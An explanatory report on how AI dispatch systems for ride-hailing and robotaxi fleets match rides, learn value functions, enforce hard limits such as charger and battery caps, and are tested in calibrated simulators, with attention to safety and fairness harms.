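# AI dispatch of taxi and robotaxi fleets: simulation testing, human oversight and safety assurance

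## What a dispatch system decides and who can be harmed

Dispatch is the part of a taxi or ride-hailing service that decides which vehicle goes to which passenger and where vehicles wait between trips. Taxi companies used to have a person do this by radio, but large platforms use software. Qin, Tang and colleagues report in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* that the software at DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, matches tens of millions of trip requests a day. Software that has learned from data how to match requests to vehicles, and perhaps also how to move idle vehicles, is a dispatch agent.

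Robotaxi companies need the same function for cars without drivers. The largest in the United States is Waymo, owned by Alphabet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week. Even if each car drives safely, the system that directs them may not be safe as a whole. For example, it could fill a narrow street outside a fire station with forty carefully driven cars.

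### One ride, from request to drop-off

A passenger enters an origin and a destination, and the system quotes a fare. This pricing decision comes first and affects every later step. A higher fare reduces the number of requests and, if driver pay depends on the fare, also changes where drivers choose to work, as Qin, Zhu and Ye (2022) explain in their survey *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing*. If the passenger accepts the quote, the request joins a queue.

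DiDi at first broadcast each request to every driver within a set radius, and the first to accept got the trip. It later switched to central matching, which pairs waiting requests with available vehicles in batches. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the live system, which runs in fixed 2-second cycles. In each cycle, the dispatcher lists the candidate pairs of request and driver. For each pair, a prediction model estimates the chance that the driver will accept, that the driver will cancel afterwards, that the passenger will cancel, and that the trip will be completed. The dispatcher combines these estimates into one weight per pair, then uses the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing, to select the set of pairs with the highest total weight. It has about 200 milliseconds to complete all these steps.

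Assigning requests in batches can reduce the total wait compared with sending each rider the nearest free car. Suppose car A is 2 minutes from Ana and 3 minutes from Ben, while car B is 4 minutes from Ana and 12 from Ben. If Ana asks first, the nearest-car rule sends her A, and Ben waits 12 minutes for B, for a total of 14 minutes. If the system briefly holds both requests and assigns them together, Ben gets A and Ana gets B, and the total falls to 7 minutes. But Ana now waits 4 minutes instead of 2, so in reducing the total wait the system has also chosen who waits longer.

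A 2-second cycle means 43,200 rounds of matching a day in each market, and no person can review a decision that the software must finish in a fifth of a second. People can only act on the objective, the rules around it, or the fleet as a whole. The time limit also constrains the use of other software. Lyu and colleagues use a large language model to write behavioural profiles of groups of drivers and passengers, but the model runs entirely in advance, and the live dispatcher only looks up the stored results.

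After the match, the driver may decline, but Qin and colleagues at DiDi report that drivers seldom do, because the company's incentives encourage them to accept. The passenger can also cancel, usually because of a long pick-up. Otherwise, the car collects the passenger, drives to the destination and becomes available again.

When a vehicle is idle, the dispatch system decides whether to send it to an area where the operator expects demand. This is called repositioning. *The Robotaxi Placement Problem* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision on its own. The operator must place the cars before it knows where riders will appear, and each car can take only one rider, so parking the whole fleet at the busiest corner works badly when riders call from elsewhere. The paper proves that choosing waiting spots at random, with probability proportional to expected demand, keeps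 the expected total pick-up distance within twice the best achievable.

A dispatch system for electric robotaxis can also send cars to charge. In *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao (2026) estimate that the Jaguar cars in Waymo's fleet can run down their batteries in about six hours of continuous city driving and then need around an hour at a depot. In their model, the best policy sets a battery threshold for each location. Cars below it return to the depot, and only cars above it may reposition. In a case study using New York trip records, this policy raised profit by at least 10.5% over one that ignored battery level.

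### What the software learns, and from what

Reinforcement learning trains software through feedback on the results of its choices. In the terms used in the survey by Qin and colleagues, an agent in some *state* takes an *action*, receives a *reward*, and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The aim of training is to find the policy that earns the most total reward over time, rather than the most at the next step.

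DiDi's version treats each driver as an agent. The state is a cell on a hexagonal map plus a time slot of a few minutes. The action is to serve a particular request, to stay idle or to cruise empty. The reward is the price of the trip, or zero for an idle driver. From records of real trips the system learns a value function, an estimate of the future reward from having a vehicle at a given place and time. Each recorded trip adjusts the estimate a little:

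V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the state before the trip, s′ the state after it, r the reward, γ a discount on later income and α the size of the step. Suppose the current estimate for a cell is 50 yuan, and a driver there takes a 20-yuan trip that ends in a cell worth 45. Ignoring the discount, the trip suggests a value of 20 + 45 = 65 yuan. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 50 to 65, which makes it 51.5. Over a month of trips by all drivers, these updates produce a map of expected income across the city at different times of day. Suburbs are valuable before the morning rush, and the centre is valuable before the evening rush.

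*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes DiDi's system as using reinforcement learning to supply the long-run values, while a conventional optimiser still makes the matches. Learning has a smaller part in dispatch than the phrase "AI dispatch" might suggest.

Developers usually train such an agent in a simulator because it learns by trial and error, and many of its early decisions are bad. On the street, each bad decision would leave a passenger at the kerb. A simulator can also run the same evening under ten different policies, which is impossible in a real city. DiDi is a partial exception. Qin and colleagues judged real markets much more complex than any simulator, so they learned the value function from recorded trips and used the simulator to compare policies before live tests, though one of their earlier models did mix simulated trips into the training data.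 Training on recorded trips also keeps the agent's early mistakes from affecting real passengers.

A reward equal to the trip price does not account for blocked streets or neighbourhoods that never get a car. Training will not discourage an outcome that does not reduce the reward, so the operator has to use a different objective or fixed rules to cover anything else it cares about.

### Driving software, dispatch software, staff

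The driving software in each vehicle perceives the road, steers, brakes, and decides whether a gap is wide enough. The dispatch system assigns tasks to vehicles across the whole fleet, such as collecting a passenger, waiting in a district, or going to charge, but it does not steer them. Human staff support both systems, but their work differs considerably between the two.

For the driving software, the staff provide remote assistance, which means responding to a driverless vehicle's requests for help without steering it. Waymo says that the car starts the exchange, that staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles, and that the car's software can use or reject the advice. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) adds that the car keeps using its own information while it waits for an answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck that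 received no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. About 70 of Waymo's assistance staff are on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles in the fleet.

These descriptions cover help for one vehicle at a time. Someone helping a car past a traffic cone cannot tell that the dispatch system has sent thirty more cars down the same road. Catching that takes people who watch the whole fleet and have the authority to redirect it. Operators do give fleet-level orders. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, for instance, Waymo had already started calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power.

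Decisions in one layer can also add work in another. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. The rate held steady from the previous quarter at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, while miles rose and rides fell. So a repositioning policy that sends empty cars on longer trips probably makes more work for the assistance staff, even if every trip ends without incident.

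### Fleets with drivers and fleets without

A dispatch instruction to a human driver is closer to an offer. The driver can turn down a trip and can usually ignore a suggestion to reposition, which is why platforms often pay drivers to follow one. A driver who sees a flooded underpass or a police cordon can go round it, phone the passenger, or give up and log off. This discretion works as a safety feature, though it isn't part of the dispatch software, because hundreds of drivers each judge their own instructions and many bad ones are never carried out.

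A robotaxi fleet has no such filter. Its driving software can reject an unsafe manoeuvre, and may stop or take another route, but it doesn't check whether the trip makes sense or whether too many other cars have been sent on the same one. Caragiannis and colleagues call these fleets "fully centrally controlled" and see this as an opportunity, because the operator can put every idle car exactly where it wants. But central control also means that nearly every car that receives a mistaken instruction will follow it.

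Central control also has safety advantages. An operator can order 3,000 driverless cars out of a district and expect them to go, provided the connection holds, whereas a platform can only ask its drivers to leave. The operator also doesn't need to predict driver acceptance or driver cancellation, two of DiDi's four predictions.

### The harms

A safety harm, in the strict sense, is physical injury or an increased risk of it. Only some dispatch errors cause this kind of harm.

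Blocked roads can harm people when they delay firefighters, paramedics or police. One stuck car is mainly a failure of the driving layer. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to climb into one and drive it to a parking garage. A blockage becomes a dispatch harm when the system has gathered many cars in one place, or keeps sending more after the first ones stop. The worst case is when a single cause halts a large part of the fleet at once, as in the San Francisco blackout and the stoppage in Wuhan.

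A passenger stranded in a car that has stopped in a live traffic lane is in physical danger, and someone whose ride never arrives at two in the morning may be too. Most unserved requests, though, are only an inconvenience. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compile operators' filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, put Waymo's fulfilment rate at 95.5% of 3.9 million requests in the last quarter of 2025. That leaves roughly 175,000 requests without a completed ride, but the total doesn't show how many of them put someone in danger.

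Added empty driving does harm mostly by increasing congestion. It affects safety only because more driving means more chances to hit someone, even with no passenger in the car. The amount of added empty driving is disputed. *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (Streetsblog New York City, 2026) summarises a report by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, which found 0.71 empty miles per passenger mile for Waymo in California, against 0.49 for Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York. At those rates, Waymo drives about 45% more empty miles and 14.8% more total miles for the same passenger miles. In *Waymo Speaks* (Streetsblog USA, 2026), a Waymo policy manager objected that California is far less dense than New York, and that denser demand shortens the trip to the next passenger.

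The objection has some merit, and other estimates for human-driven fleets vary. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) estimates that about a third of ride-hail distance in Toronto is driven without passengers. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) cites an earlier estimate above 40% for conventional services and gives its own figure of about 46% for Waymo in California from August 2023 to December 2025.

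The policy manager also argues that Waymo's interests match the city's because it pays for every empty mile itself, while Uber and Lyft leave that cost to their drivers. The incentive is real, but the share of Waymo's California miles without a rider still rose from 41.1% to 47.9% in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard's possible explanations are a fleet that grew ahead of demand, cars positioned for new territory, and the after-effects of a pause in freeway service. At least the first two would be business decisions that a cost-conscious operator might make again.

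Where idle cars may wait also greatly affects how far they drive empty. In a study that Waymo requested, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Irvine simulated 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. Letting the cars wait at the kerb takes up kerb space, but *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026), written by a policy manager, reports that it cut empty miles in the simulation by more than 60%.

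A dispatch system can unfairly leave some districts poorly served without anyone intending it. Qin and colleagues explain that DiDi's basic matcher did not weight matches by trip price, though that seems a natural way to raise income. When requests outnumber drivers, price weights send cars to the most expensive trips, and the system repeatedly passes over short ones. A neighbourhood where most trips are short would then get poor service. Thin data could make this worse, because DiDi's first learned value table had no sound way to estimate the value of places and times that no driver had visited. In California, outsiders cannot check for the problem because the public filings redact trips per census tract.

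Drivers bear the harm when work is allocated unfairly. DiDi's objective is the total income of all drivers, which is the same whether two drivers earn 200 yuan each or one earns 300 and the other 100. Its learned weights partly counter this by giving priority, when drivers outnumber requests, to the driver whose current location has poorer prospects. Qin and colleagues count this as a gain in fairness. It reduces the effect of where a driver happens to be, but does less for a driver who loses out because of a prediction about how he will behave. That prediction may rest partly on what other drivers did, since the profiles of Lyu and colleagues describe groups.

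## Setting the dispatch agent's objective and hard limits

An operator controls a dispatch agent mainly through its reward and hard limits that apply regardless of the reward. Both take effect when the system evaluates each possible pairing of a request and a vehicle.

### From a learned value to a match

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the value function with two Lyft drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300 before logging off and the other $150, so the value of an available driver in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225. In practice the software, like DiDi's, corrects its estimate a little after each trip rather than at the end of a driver's day, a method called temporal-difference learning.

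The weight of a pairing has the same form as that correction. At DiDi, Qin and colleagues use

w = fare + γᵗ V(destination) − V(present location)

Here γ is again the discount, and t is the time needed to reach the passenger and complete the trip. The full version also discounts the fare, so a long pick-up lowers the first two terms. In this example, a car's present location has a value of 8, two requests are waiting, and the discount is set to 1 so that it has no effect.

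| Request | Fare | Value at destination | Value at present location | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 8 | 12 + 5 − 8 = 9 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 |

A greedy rule that takes the highest fare picks A, but the learned rule picks B because B's destination is worth 7 more, which outweighs the 2 lost in fare.

In a real batch of many cars and requests, the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm picks the set of pairs with the largest total w, using each car and each request at most once. *Deep reinforcement learning for the dynamic vehicle dispatching problem* (2023) points out that this method assumes the value of the whole fleet separates into one value per driver. The assumption keeps the learning problem small, but it also means that a basic table of places and times doesn't record whether ten other cars are already heading to the same place.

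The learned values affect matching only when there are too few cars or too few requests. Suppose a second car stands somewhere with a value of 3, so its weights are 14 for A and 19 for B. If the first car takes A and the second takes B, the total is 9 + 19 = 28. If they swap, it is 14 + 14 = 28 again. When every car and every request is matched, the values don't affect which car takes which request, and pick-up time decides the pairing through the discount. If only one car is free, B gets the ride and A waits. If both cars are free but B is the only request, the second car takes it, by 19 to 14, because its current location has a lower value.

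### How quiet districts lose priority

Request A loses because its destination has a value of 5, although no rule excludes that district. A's passenger would have to pay more than 17 to be chosen over someone paying 10 for a trip to the busier district. If requests like B keep arriving faster than cars, A can lose in one batch after another. If A's fare were below 3, its weight would be negative, and the plain assignment problem would leave the car idle even if A were the only request.

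Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* presents much the same effect as a benefit. Uber uses learned values to nudge matches away from low-value places, and it includes drivers' idle time in the training data so that the model gives a lower value to trips to "dead-end locations". This is sensible for drivers who would otherwise sit unpaid at the edge of the city, but it means that a ride home for someone who lives there has lower priority than a ride downtown.

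Fewer cars then end their trips in the quiet district, so people who want to leave it probably wait longer too. Whether the district's value falls further depends on the data. Scarcity can raise a value, and Azagirre and colleagues show that driver values in Miami rose around New Year's Eve, when demand grew and drivers were short. But an agent that learns only from matched trips and idle drivers learns nothing from unserved requests, so a district with few cars could keep a low value even after demand there has grown. To detect this, an operator would have to compare service by destination as well as by pick-up point, because the riders who lose out may be requesting trips to the district from well-served areas.

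### Learning while the service runs

DiDi updated the policy of its first learned dispatcher only every few days or weeks. In early 2020, when the pandemic had made old records a poor guide to demand, Lyft started work on a system that learns online, meaning that it updates the values from live results while it makes matches.

Every few seconds, Lyft's software matches a batch using the current values, then uses the outcome of that batch to correct them. A matched pair contributes its fare and the value of its destination. For an idle driver, the software records a four-second "trip" that pays nothing, so the value of a place sinks while drivers wait there. Lyft's weight also allows for cancellation:

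w = r + (1 − p)(γᵈ V(destination) − V(present location))

In this formula, r is the expected fare, d the length of the trip and p the chance that it is cancelled. A cancelled trip doesn't take the car to the destination, so a high p shrinks the part of the weight that depends on location.

Some places have too few trips to support their own estimate, so Lyft calculates each value as a weighted sum of simpler factors, such as nearby map cells (with closer cells counting for more), the time of day and the type of vehicle. Azagirre and colleagues rejected a deep neural network, which could have represented finer detail, because they judged it not transparent enough to run in real time in such a critical part of the business. With a weighted sum, an engineer who sees a strange match has a better chance of tracing it to particular numbers.

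*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes DiDi's own online version, which it later deployed in one large international city. The values depend only on location and start at zero, and the system updates them every 10 seconds to follow recent requests. Reports of each trip's outcome would arrive too slowly, so the system learns from the expected outcome at the moment of matching. If request B has an 80% chance of completion, the update's target is 0.8 × (10 + 12) + 0.2 × 8 = 19.2, instead of the 22 it would be if completion were certain.

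The software also replaces each price with a rolling average for the cell where the trip starts. Otherwise, one evening's promotion could make a district look permanently lucrative. The balance between fare and learned value shifts during the day as the table fills with data. In one large city, tuning in simulation set the weight on the fare at 0.43 at the start of the day and 0.008 at the end. With those settings, late-evening matches would depend almost entirely on what the agent had learned since morning.

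Uber instead retrains its value function weekly and uses it in over 400 cities. It compares the function's predictions with what drivers later earned, and if accuracy falls, the matching system automatically relies on the learned values less often.

Online learning makes a dispatch system harder to approve because the values it uses keep changing after engineers test them. The formula that turns these values into matches stays the same, as do any limits the operator enforces outside the learned part.

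### Extending the method to repositioning

A dispatcher can also use a value function to decide where to send an idle car. The simplest rule sends it to the neighbouring cell with the highest value, after subtracting the cost of driving there. But if every idle car follows this rule using the same values, cars that start in the same cell will all go to the same place. A repositioning method for driverless cars therefore has to account for where the other cars are going.

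One approach is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many agents learn in the same environment and affect one another's results. *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (2022) describes several repositioning methods that treat each vehicle as an agent. One coordinates the agents by having them also learn from the distribution of available vehicles and orders across the city.

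Treating each vehicle as an agent takes a lot of computing when there are thousands of them. *CoRide* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) makes each map cell an agent instead, so the number of agents stays fixed as cars come and go. A cell's agent ranks the waiting orders for the cars inside it. It treats a move to a neighbouring cell as a "fake order" and ranks it alongside the real ones, so one procedure handles both matching and repositioning. Above the cell agents, a district agent covering seven cells sets a longer-term goal. Each agent also learns how much weight to give to conditions in each neighbouring area.

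Graph-based methods spread this information more generally. They represent the city as a network of cells joined to their neighbours, and a graph neural network repeatedly mixes each cell's data with its neighbours' data. After two rounds, a cell's description reflects cars and demand up to two cells away. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use two rounds to direct an electric fleet in *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch*.

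These methods make crowding less likely but don't rule it out. *LLM-ODDR* (2025), which plans matching and repositioning together every minute, requires that each car due for repositioning receive exactly one destination region. This prevents conflicting instructions to a single car, but preventing fifty cars from being sent to the same region requires a separate limit on the number of cars per region. The risk of crowding already matters for driverless fleets, because Uber now uses its value function to guide matching and repositioning of autonomous vehicles on its platform.

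### Choosing what to reward

All the weights above measure money. At DiDi, a driver receives a fixed percentage of the price, so an agent that raises total driver income also raises revenue. Similar methods with other objectives can produce quite different service.

**Waiting time.** DiDi's basic matcher minimises pick-up distance, which is known at the moment of matching, whereas pick-up time must be forecast. An average over matched trips leaves out passengers who never get a car, so it improves when a distant passenger goes unserved. DiDi therefore also monitors the response rate (the share of requests that receive a driver) and the fulfilment rate (the share that end in a completed trip).

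*A timely match for ride-hailing and ride-pooling services* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes unmatched passengers in the agent's reward. The agent decides only whether to run the matching now or hold the requests a little longer. The penalty for holding is the number of unmatched passengers multiplied by the time that passes, and the penalty for matching is the total pick-up time. In a simulator built on New York trip records, this method cut total waiting time by 3.1% for ordinary rides and 20.1% for shared ones. For shared rides, holding requests longer makes it easier to find passengers with overlapping routes, which shortens detours but lengthens the wait. A person has to choose how much a minute of detour counts against a minute of waiting in the reward.

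**Fairness between districts.** Suppose two districts have equal numbers of passengers. One policy gives them average waits of 3 and 9 minutes, and another gives both 7 minutes. An agent will choose the first policy if it is rewarded for low total waiting and the second if it is rewarded for equal service. *HCRide* (2025) measures fairness by how far waiting times diverge, both between regions and within each region. It also notes that sending drivers wherever waits are longest may make them work longer hours or far from the areas they prefer. Its algorithm tries to reduce waiting and unfairness while treating drivers' preferences as a constraint.

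**Empty distance.** DiDi's reward does not directly penalise empty driving, since cruising and parking both earn zero. If it also subtracted 1 per empty kilometre, and request B needed a 6-kilometre pick-up while A was next to the car, B's weight would fall from 14 to 8 and the dispatcher would choose A, whose weight is 9. A regulator that penalises empty driving in effect adds this term to the operator's reward.

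An agent can improve on one measure while passengers get worse service on another. In a live trial in one of DiDi's smaller cities, Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues found that the learned dispatcher raised total driver income by 0.145%, but the completion rate (the share of requests that ended in a served trip) fell by 1.102%. A company that measured only driver income would have missed this decline. If the number of requests was about the same under both policies, fewer passengers were served and the average completed trip brought in roughly 1.3% more money.

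The income gain is small enough to be noise, and in another small city all the reported measures fell. Simulations of a larger city showed a similar trade-off among three learned methods. The new dispatcher raised completed trips the most, by 1.64%, but raised income the least, by 1.36%. An earlier method raised income by 1.96%. All three methods beat the old matcher on both measures, so the choice between them depended on which measure mattered more to DiDi.

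### Why a penalty is not a limit

An operator can reasonably trade some income for shorter waits. But it shouldn't send a car that lacks the charge to finish its trip, or add a car to a street that is already full, to improve either one. The easiest way to discourage such outcomes is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the agent can still choose them when the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

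Suppose request B ends at a fire station, on a street that fire engines need. A penalty of 4 lowers B's weight from 14 to 10, which is still higher than A's 9. A penalty of 6 lowers it to 8, so A is chosen. But if B's fare rises from 10 to 13 on a busy evening, its weight returns to 11 and the car goes to the fire station. A much larger penalty would cover more of these cases, but it can make training unstable, and an agent that has rarely encountered the forbidden situation may estimate the penalty badly.

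Automatic tuning may also change the size of the penalty that engineers first set. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues used an automated search to find weights that maximised a business measure such as total driver income. The search set the weight on long pick-ups between 0.22 and 0.55 in one city, but between 0.002 and 0.004 in another, which almost removes the penalty. That does little harm when the penalty is for pick-up distance, but if it had represented a safety rule, the same search would have almost removed that rule in the second city.

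Some algorithms adjust the penalty during training until average violations fall to a set level. Nguyen and colleagues object that these methods satisfy a limit only on average. A fleet that draws 4,000 kilowatts half the time and 10,000 the other half meets an average limit of 7,000 kilowatts, but it can still trip the feeder line that supplies its chargers.

### Three ways to impose a hard limit

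Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. DiDi removes driver-passenger pairs that are too far apart, and Lyft also filters pairs before matching, though both do this mainly for efficiency and service. A robotaxi operator could mask every trip that leaves the operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which its cars can drive themselves. Masking works well when the system can check each vehicle on its own, but not when cars share a limit. For example, ten cars may each pass the check for a charging station with only five plugs.

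Constrained optimisation deals with shared limits by writing them into the matching problem. For instance, the operator could cap the number of cars sent to a given street at six. A correct solver then can't return a plan that sends seven. But such limits usually take the problem outside the form that the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm solves, so the operator needs a more general solver, which may not finish in time.

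A third approach puts a rule-based check after the agent. Qin and colleagues report that DiDi applies many business requirements this way when its model doesn't already include them. Such a check can be short enough for an outsider to audit, and it keeps working whatever the agent has learned. But if the check only deletes bad instructions, the passengers affected are left without a car. The check also has to examine the whole batch of instructions, along with the cars already on their way, because an instruction sending a seventh car to the street looks harmless by itself.

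These methods enforce only the limits that someone has written down. They also depend on their data, so a mask built on yesterday's road closures will allow the agent to send cars down a street that closed this morning.

### An electric fleet under battery and charger limits

Nguyen and colleagues combine all three methods. They used New York taxi records to simulate 1,000 electric cars, with the city divided into 3,824 hexagonal cells. The 150 charging stations had five plugs each and together could draw no more than 7,000 kilowatts. Every five minutes, the system assigned each car to serve a request, move to a neighbouring cell or charge.

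A mask first removes any request that a car's battery can't cover, counting the drive to the passenger, the trip and a safety reserve. The learned agent then proposes an action for each car, and a charging power if that action is charging. Nguyen and colleagues call these proposals "intentions", because no car acts on them yet.

The proposals go to an optimiser, which solves a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with both yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities. It looks for the plan that maximises revenue minus driving and electricity costs, minus a penalty that grows as the plan departs from the agent's proposals. The plan must stay within the number of plugs and the total power available, and keep each car at or above its minimum charge. If the optimiser has not finished after three seconds, it returns the best valid plan it has found. If it has found none, a simple rule assigns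 each car a permitted action, in order from the emptiest battery to the fullest.

The agent also trains against demand that differs from the records. Its objective is

max over policies π of [ min over P, with W(P, P̂) ≤ ρ, of the expected return of π under P ]

P̂ is the recorded pattern of demand and travel times, and P is an altered version of it. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other. The limit ρ caps this distance. In this study, the distance also reflects the map, so a smooth local shift in demand counts as a smaller change than a scattered one. In the "distributionally robust" part of the method, training includes a search for the permitted pattern under which the current policy performs worst, and the agent learns from that pattern.

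On seven days held out of training, the full system earned a net profit of $1.22 million. A greedy rule earned $0.58 million, and the three other learned methods earned between $0.63 million and $0.70 million. One of these, a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic used without an optimiser, reached a peak charging load of 14,465 kilowatts, about twice the limit. The full system stayed under the limit, with a peak of 6,999 kilowatts. Another method, which treated each car as a separate agent, also stayed under the limit but peaked at only about 3,000 kilowatts, leaving more than half of the available power unused.

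Nguyen and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Profit fell to $0.66 million without the optimiser, but only to $1.18 million without the robust training. Most of the gain therefore came from the optimiser, while the robust training named in the study's title added about 3%. The optimiser itself seeks revenue, and the study doesn't test it without a learned agent, so it is hard to tell how much the learning contributed. The test days came from the same month as the training days, so the results show how the system copes with ordinary variation but not with a storm or a transit strike.

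The study supports the claim about hard limits better than the claim about robustness. But the guarantee applies only to the plan, and a car could still break a limit in actual driving. For example, the battery check assumes a fixed energy use per unit of distance, so on a very cold night a car could run low on a trip that the mask had allowed.

Speed is another obstacle to using the system in a live service. Each decision took about five seconds on average, which fits into a five-minute interval but not into DiDi's 2-second matching cycle. An operator could perhaps use the slower optimiser for charging and repositioning and a faster method for matching.

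The fallback rule works because the study assumes that a car can always stay idle and use no energy. Staying idle is a safe default for the power grid, but the limit may need to prevent a driverless car from doing so in a traffic lane or outside a fire station.

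## Building and calibrating the fleet simulator

Nguyen and colleagues report profits from a simulated city, and many other published gains from learned dispatch also come from simulations. These figures depend on both the dispatch agent and the developers' assumptions about passengers, drivers and roads. Many developers use a replay simulator, which re-runs recorded requests and vehicle availability under a different dispatch policy. Others generate new requests that resemble the recorded ones.

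### Requests and vehicles

The simplest way to simulate demand is to replay a recorded day of requests. In *Pattern Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Order Dispatching*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a simulator from 30 days of DiDi data for Chengdu and left the requests unchanged. But such records leave out people who opened the app, saw a long wait and didn't request a ride. A replay therefore misses the extra riders a new policy would attract by shortening waits. It also keeps requests from riders who would give up if the policy made waits longer.

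Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Collaborative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Fleet Management*, instead drew simulated orders at random from the real orders in the same ten-minute interval. This produces as many different days as the developers want, but it weakens sudden local surges. If a stadium emptied on one of seven recorded days, every simulated day would include a few of the stadium's passengers but almost never the whole crowd.

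Public data can also be imprecise about locations. New York's ride-hailing records give only a zone for each end of a trip, so *RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026) placed each request at random within half a kilometre of the zone's centre. It also assigned each request between one and four passengers, with each number equally likely. If most real requests are for one or two people, the simulated cars fill up too soon and shared rides look less useful than they are.

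Simulating only a fraction of the market to save computing time causes a different error. *FleetPy* (Engelhardt, Dandl and colleagues, 2022) simulated a tenth of Manhattan's taxi trips with 380 cars. If idle cars are scattered at random, the typical distance to the nearest one grows with the square root of the reduction, so with a tenth of the cars it is about 3.2 times as long. Pick-ups then take longer than in the full market, and passengers with overlapping routes are harder to find.

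To model vehicle supply, developers often replay the hours that real drivers worked. Wan and colleagues do this, as does *A Data-driven Spatiotemporal Simulator for Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2024). This method leaves out how drivers respond to their earnings. If a new policy cut incomes in the suburbs, some real drivers there would log off early, but the simulated drivers would work the same shifts as before.

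Drivers' recorded movements are harder to reuse in a simulation than their recorded hours. A driver's record might show her at the airport at 9:10 because she took a passenger there at 8:30. If the simulation gives that passenger to another driver, the rest of her recorded morning no longer fits. *Gaining Insights in a Simulated Marketplace with Machine Learning at Uber* (Chen and Wang, 2019) describes how Uber dealt with this. A routing engine moves drivers who have a passenger. A decision tree sorts idle drivers by circumstances, such as whether it is rush hour, and each branch ends in a table of probabilities for moving from one map cell to another. The simulator uses these probabilities to pick a cell, then picks a random point inside it.

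Uber aimed to reproduce the distribution of drivers across the city rather than each driver's path, because its matching and pricing algorithms depend mostly on the distribution. This is reasonable for those algorithms, but it makes the simulator a poor tool for checking whether a policy treats individual drivers fairly. The simulator's probabilities also come from drivers who had learned where the old policy gave them work.

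A robotaxi operator avoids most of these problems because it sets its cars' schedules and movements itself, but it needs to model charging. In FleetPy's charging model, each car books a particular socket for a particular period.

### Acceptance and cancellation

In the simulator of Wan and colleagues, drivers follow every dispatch instruction once they log on, which describes a robotaxi fleet better than a taxi fleet with human drivers. Passengers can withdraw in either kind of fleet, and simulators differ in when they allow it. In RideGym's tests, a passenger withdraws after three minutes without a match. *A multi-functional simulation platform for on-demand ride service operations* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each passenger a maximum wait for a match and a probability of cancelling after a match if the car is too far away. Drivers in this simulator can also refuse distant passengers.

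Engelhardt and colleagues tested how much such rules matter by running two versions of their Manhattan simulation. In one, passengers accepted any offer of a pick-up within six minutes. In the other, all passengers accepted waits of up to four minutes, and the chance of acceptance then fell linearly to zero at six minutes, so half would refuse a five-minute wait.

With the more impatient passengers, the fleet served fewer people, but the share who received no offer also fell, because each refusal left a car free for someone else. A simulator in which nobody refuses therefore overstates both completed trips and the shortage of cars. An operator that used it to size a fleet could buy cars it doesn't need.

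### Travel times, and fleets that slow the roads

The 2018 simulator of Lin and colleagues divides Chengdu into 504 hexagons instead of modelling roads, and a car sent to the next hexagon always arrives at the next ten-minute step. Feng and colleagues use the real street network, and their validation run gives cars an average speed of 23 km/h. The RideGym tests use 35 km/h for Manhattan. A 5-kilometre trip takes 13 minutes at 23 km/h and under 9 minutes at 35 km/h, so the higher speed can raise the number of trips a car completes by about half.

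FleetPy's Manhattan tests show that a fleet simulator needs more than the right average speed. Engelhardt and colleagues compared separate travel times for each street, which changed over the day, with a single citywide factor that gave the same average speed. With separate times, the fastest routes were quicker because drivers could avoid slow streets, so fewer requests went unserved at some hours. The researchers also tried one constant factor for the whole simulation, which makes traffic too fast at rush hour, when a shortage of cars is most likely.

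All these versions fix travel times in advance. Recorded times include ordinary congestion and any congestion caused by the old fleet, but they don't change with the new policy. If the dispatcher sent forty cars down the street outside the fire station, all forty would arrive on schedule because the simulated cars wouldn't slow each other down.

In a traffic simulator such as SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) or MATSim, vehicles can delay one another, so a fleet that drives more can slow the roads for itself and everyone else. SUMO is microscopic, meaning it tracks individual vehicles and their interactions, such as lane changes. MATSim is mesoscopic, meaning it represents traffic in less detail but still lets travel times change with the number of vehicles. It simulates a day repeatedly and scores the travellers' plans after each run.

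A small delay can matter because the gains from better dispatch are also small. Suppose 1,000 cars are always busy and each trip takes 20 minutes, including the pick-up, so the fleet completes 3,000 trips an hour. If a new policy's extra driving lengthens every trip by 1%, to 20.2 minutes, the total falls to about 2,970. That loss would cancel more than half of a gain like the 1.64% rise in completed trips that DiDi's researchers found in simulation.

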